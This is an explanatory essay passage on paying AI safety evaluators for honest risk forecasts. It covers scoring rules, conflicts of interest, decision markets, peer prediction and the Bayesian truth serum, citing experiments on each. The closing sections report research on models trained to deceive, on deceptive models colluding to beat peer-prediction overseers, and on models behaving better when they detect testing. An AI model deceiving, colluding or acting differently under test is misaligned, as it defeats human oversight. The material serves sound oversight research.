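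Other claims will never be confirmed or refuted. Nobody will run an experiment to find out whether a model could guide a skilled group all the way to a biological weapon. If a model has a hidden goal but never acts on it, evaluators have nothing to observe. A company could in principle score estimates of a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, but in almost every year an evaluator who said zero would score slightly better than one who gave the correct probability.

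Even for ordinary risks, evaluators take a long time to build a track record. Suppose each release has a 5% chance of an incident, and one evaluator always reports 5% while another always reports 10%. It would take about 300 independent releases before the difference between their average scores was clearly larger than chance would produce. Payment for accuracy is therefore more practical for test results, which can number in the hundreds, than for incidents.

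### Stakes outside the payment

An evaluator with a stake in the release can weigh that stake against the cost of misreporting. Suppose the company releases a model if the evaluator puts the risk at 10% or less, scores the forecast against a second test whether or not it releases the model, and sets b at $10,000. The evaluator privately gains $400 from a release. If they believe the risk is 25%, reporting 10% costs them 10,000 × 0.15² = $225, for a net gain of $175. If they believe it is 30%, reporting 10% costs $400, which cancels the gain. Anyone who believes the risk is between 10% and 30% therefore gains by misreporting, and the company would see their forecasts cluster at 10%.

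In general, an evaluator who gains g from crossing the line should misreport if their belief is on the wrong side and less than √(g ÷ b) from it. To confine misreporting to beliefs within a distance w of the line, the company needs

b = g ÷ w².

The amounts in the table are illustrations, but they show how quickly the necessary payment grows.

| Private gain from release | Payment b that confines lying to within 5 percentage points | Within 1 percentage point |
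|---|---|---|
| $400 | $160,000 | $4 million |
| $50,000, such as the profit on an auditor's next contract | $20 million | $500 million |
| $1 million, such as the rise in an employee's shares | $400 million | $10 billion |

No company will offer an auditor $500 million for a forecast. Gujarat's modest bonuses probably worked because the other reforms had already removed most of the auditors' reason to please the factories. Payment for accuracy can encourage people with little else at stake to be careful, but it can't overcome a serious conflict of interest.

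Some stakes rise steadily with the reported probability instead of jumping at a threshold. If each extra percentage point of reported safety is worth $40 to an evaluator, the evaluator does best by overstating safety by 20 points when b is $10,000. In general, the best overstatement is k ÷ 2b, where k is the evaluator's gain from moving the report from 0 to 1. A company that knew k could subtract the overstatement, unless it had pushed the report to the end of the scale.

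*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating experts when the decision goes against their interests. In the example, the company would pay the evaluator an extra $400 whenever it held the model back, to offset the gain they would have made from a release. This requires the company to know how much the evaluator gains from a release. If the gain is really $600, a release is still worth $200 more to them than a hold, and anyone within 14 points of the line still benefits from lying. If the gain is only $100, a hold is worth $300 more to them than a release, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger.

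### Combining several probabilities

The method used to pool a panel's forecasts affects how far an evaluator must exaggerate to change the result. To move a linear average of five forecasts by one point, one evaluator has to move their own by five, which costs 25 times as much under the quadratic rule as a one-point move. The evaluator with the $400 stake therefore gains by lying only if the panel's average is within 4 points of the line, compared with 20 points when they report alone. Two evaluators who each have that stake can together move the average by up to 8 points.

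A logarithmic pool converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back. This gives extreme reports much more weight. Suppose four evaluators put the risk at 5%:

| Fifth evaluator's report | Linear average | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 0% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 24% | 19% | 5% |

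With a release line at 2%, one captured auditor could get the model released under the logarithmic pool by reporting 0.001%. For an auditor who believed 5%, this would cost only $25 under the quadratic rule but about $3,800 under the logarithmic rule described earlier, so a company that wants a logarithmic pool should at least pair it with logarithmic payments. The linear average protects better against false reassurance, because one report of zero can remove only a fifth of the total, but it offers little protection against a rival who reports 99%. The median resists both, but a specialist's sincere report of 99% would also have little effect on it.

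### When the forecast decides what happens

The example so far assumes that the company scores the forecast whether or not it releases the model. If it can score forecasts only for models it releases, a forecast high enough to block release is never tested. Suppose the company pays nothing when it holds a model back, and the release threshold is still 10%. An evaluator who believes the risk is 30% earns nothing by saying so. By reporting 10%, they get the model released and earn an average of $7,500. The payment for accuracy therefore gives even an evaluator with no other stake in the release a reason to understate the risk.

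Markets have the same difficulty. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on the outcome of each possible decision and the organiser cancels the bets on decisions not taken. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast.

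If this expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns zero because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the expert knows is worse, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Manipulation can even be free. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that bets on a rejected option have no financial effect. A rival developer could bet that a model was dangerous until the company withheld it, and the rival would then get its money back.

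Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that the conflict is general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) summarises their result: under a symmetric rule, which treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker can't both be sure of identifying the option they like best and always choose it. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. This is because experts have no reason to be accurate about an option that the company will certainly reject.

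Chen and colleagues propose that the company choose by lottery and divide the payment by the probability of the option drawn. Suppose the company gives a model that looks dangerous a 1% chance of release. If the lottery selects release, the company multiplies the payment by 100, to as much as $1 million if b is $10,000. On average, experts then earn what they would if the company could observe every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be chosen count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any.

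The lottery is hard to justify for a dangerous model. If the risk of a serious incident is 30%, a 1% chance of release adds a 0.3% chance of an incident just to keep the forecasters honest. Lowering the chance of release to 0.1% reduces that danger tenfold but raises the largest payment to $10 million. The company would also be tempted to break its promise if the lottery selected release, and experts who expected it to do so would lose their reason to be accurate.

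A company can avoid the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each option. Chen and colleagues prove that this works for a broad class of preferences, including those of a decision-maker who wants the highest expected value. For a line at 10%, the payments could be:

- $9,100 if the expert recommends a hold
- $9,900 if the expert recommends release and there is no incident
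- $1,900 if the expert recommends release and there is an incident

Release also pays $9,100 on average at a risk of 10%, so the expert prefers release below that risk and a hold above it. In 2020 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterised the rules that produce honest recommendations. These rules in effect give or sell the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. Besides the recommendation itself, they can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal only the recommended option's expected value.

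The company loses information this way, because an expert who recommends a hold doesn't have to say whether the risk is 11% or 90%. Outside stakes still affect the recommendation. An expert who privately gains $400 from release would recommend it up to a risk of 15%, and one who gains more than $7,200 would recommend it whatever the risk.

Hudson instead proposes making forecasters compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Their combined payment is then the same whatever the company decides, so they can't both profit by steering it towards a decision whose outcome is easy to predict. This doesn't remove the incentive that two auditors share when both want the developer's next contract.

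### Limited trials and random checks

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists lotteries, compensation and competition among several ways to separate the score from the decision. Another is to score forecasts against a substitute outcome, or an outcome observed before the decision. For example, an AI company could pay evaluators according to how well they predict the results of a month-long trial with 1,000 vetted users, and run the trial regardless of what they forecast.

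Such a trial provides little evidence about rare or deliberate harm. If none of 1,000 users has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 people among 100 million users. Vetted users also aren't the people most likely to attempt a cyberattack, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. For some hazards, giving even 1,000 users access would be too dangerous, so the trial would have to take place in a closed test environment.

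The company can also use the lottery to decide which tests to run instead of whether to release a model. Evaluators could forecast the results of 50 tests. A second team would then run ten of them, chosen at random, and the company would multiply the payments by five. Each test would have a chance of being run, as the theorem requires, without exposing the public to a model that the panel considers dangerous. Evaluators without large outside stakes would forecast honestly. The panel would still have to judge what the results implied about a release.

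### Peer prediction

When no test can settle a claim, a company could base evaluators' pay on how their reports compare with one another. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, does this and corrects for how unusual each finding is, so it doesn't simply pay for agreement.

Suppose 10% of models have a certain hazard. An evaluator's test produces a warning for 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. The organiser and the evaluators all know these figures. The method then works like this:

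1. The organiser calculates what each result implies about a colleague's independent test of the same model. After a warning, there is a 43% chance that the colleague also gets one. After a clear result, the chance is 12%.
2. Each evaluator reports "warning" or "clear".
3. The organiser treats a report of "warning" as a forecast of 43% that the colleague will report a warning, and "clear" as a forecast of 12%.
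4. The organiser scores that forecast against the colleague's actual report, using the quadratic rule.

With b at $1,000, the payments are:

| | Colleague reports "warning" | Colleague reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports "warning" | $674 | $816 |
| Evaluator reports "clear" | $220 | $986 |

If the colleague reports honestly, an evaluator whose test gave a warning expects $755 for reporting it and $657 for hiding it. If evaluators were paid simply for agreeing, this one would hide the warning, because the colleague's test is more likely to be clear. An evaluator with a clear result expects $897 for reporting it and $799 for giving a false warning.

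However, if both evaluators always report "clear", each gets $986 every time, while honest reporting earns an average of only $873. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the honest equilibrium typically isn't the one that pays best. Outside stakes also remain a problem, because honesty pays only $98 more than lying here, so b would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh an auditor's $50,000 contract.

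The organiser also has to know how common the hazard is and how reliable the tests are, and nobody has these figures for a new hazard in a new model. Waggoner and Chen observe in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that existing methods need assumptions of this kind, either about what the organiser knows or about how participants' information is related.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Participants give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Its score is

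ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Participants earn a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

People with a certain finding usually expect it to be more common than people without it do. In the same example, evaluators with a warning predict that 43% of the group will have one, and those with a clear result predict 12%. For a very large group of honest evaluators, the scores would be:

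| Model and answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, "warning" | 80% | 33% | +0.88 |
| Hazardous, "clear" | 20% | 62% | −1.14 |
| Not hazardous, "warning" | 10% | 13% | −0.29 |
| Not hazardous, "clear" | 90% | 85% | +0.06 |

An evaluator who gets a warning thinks the model is 47% likely to be hazardous. This evaluator therefore expects a score of about +0.26 for reporting the warning and −0.50 for hiding it, although most colleagues will probably report "clear". An evaluator who gets a clear result expects +0.03 for reporting it and −0.26 for reporting a false warning.

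The participants still need a shared view of how common the hazard is and how the tests work. The original method also works better for a survey of hundreds of employees than for a panel of five, because one report in a panel that small changes all the averages. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes proposed a version for small groups in 2012.

### What people did when researchers paid them this way

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a 2012 survey about questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 responded anonymously. They told one group that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice and that truthful answers would increase the donation. They told the control group only about the donation.

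In the control group, 15.6% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 22.5% in the truth-serum group. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though so few people admitted this that the difference could be chance. The incentive had little effect on admissions of practices that respondents considered easy to defend.

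The increase suggests that some people in the control group hid what they had done. It is weaker evidence for Prelec's formula, because the researchers gave respondents a link to his article but didn't explain the scoring. Respondents may have reacted to being told that lying would cost a charity money. A company could try a similar promise in an anonymous staff survey, but it would have to calculate the scores as these researchers did.

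In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction in online games with about 2,000 people. Players imagined trick-or-treating at a house that gave out two kinds of sweets in unknown proportions. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. In the first version, three players repeated this for 20 rounds and earned money depending on how their claims matched. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

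Honest players could expect 91 cents a round, but if everyone always claimed to have M&M's, each player got $1.50. By the end, players had settled on always claiming M&M's in about 46% of the games, and on honesty in only about 5%. Making it equally profitable for everyone to claim M&M's or for everyone to claim gummy bears didn't help, because players in 36% of games then settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet.

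Gao and colleagues next tried payments under which it was no longer stable, or no longer profitable, for all four players to give the same answer. Players mostly stopped doing so, but they didn't settle on honesty in any game. In the last version, players could expect 50 cents for honesty and 15 cents for uniform answers, yet only 16% were honest throughout. The payment tables were complicated, and many players seemed to experiment at random.

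When Gao and colleagues instead paid a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds of players told the truth in every round. These players played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment wasn't the only difference. Honesty also took no effort, because they only had to name the sweet they had received. A safety evaluator may have to spend a week on a test before having anything to report, and a flat fee gives them no reason to do the test properly. Another 2014 experiment, by Boi Faltings and colleagues, found that simple scoring of this kind could encourage effort and that workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers.

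The first experiment is the more worrying one for a small panel whose members know each other. Strangers who couldn't talk found the profitable lie within 20 rounds, so auditors who meet at every release could find it too. For evaluators with no stake in the result, a flat fee and random checks of their work look safer than peer prediction.

### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, which can answer thousands of questions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies Prelec's method to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

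Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second, often much smaller model predict the answers of other models. If A is the answer under evaluation and T is another model's answer, the score is

log P(T given A) − log P(T),

averaged over the other models. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. In one experiment they first trained a model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model doing the predicting had only 135 million parameters against its 8 billion.

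They also compared peer prediction with the usual practice of having a model judge answers directly. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They attribute this to a weak model being unable to work out the answer alone, so that an honest hint helps it a lot and a misleading one hurts it a lot.

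The results are weaker for individual questions, where the honest answer outscored the deceptive one between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Scores tracked accuracy closely across topics in mathematics, with a correlation of 0.80, but hardly at all in the humanities, at 0.02. In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Judging whether a model is safe to release probably has more in common with subjects where answers are disputed, such as the humanities, than with mathematics.

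In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask their overseer, also a language model, the simpler question of whether two responses are about the same source, such as the same document. The score is the share of matching pairs it recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus one. An overseer that recognises 80% of matching pairs and 70% of mismatched pairs gives a score of 0.5, and one that guesses gives 0.

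A model that only distorts what it knows can't raise this score, because distortion never adds information about the source. Under deliberate attacks, the method distinguished faithful responses from problematic ones with an accuracy measure of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Models asked to judge quality scored 0.54 to 0.67 on the same measure. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if models add shared but unhelpful material. For example, two models could insert the same irrelevant phrase whenever they summarise the same document.

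Collusion is also the main weakness that Qiu and colleagues report. In one set-up with four models, the method penalised a single deceptive model but rewarded deception once two or more were deceptive. When a much smaller model made the predictions, honesty usually scored better even if most of the group was deceptive. They have no general guarantee against collusion, and copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

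Shared bias can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. Evaluators who trust the same faulty test will confirm one another's mistakes, and models trained on similar data may repeat the same falsehood. Evaluators could also skip their tests and go by the developer's reputation, which would make their reports agree more than honest results from noisy tests would. A specialist gets no credit for finding something that no colleague's test can detect, because the finding doesn't help predict what the others will report. A company that uses peer prediction should therefore include some questions whose answers it can verify independently, without identifying them to evaluators, and pay for accuracy on those.
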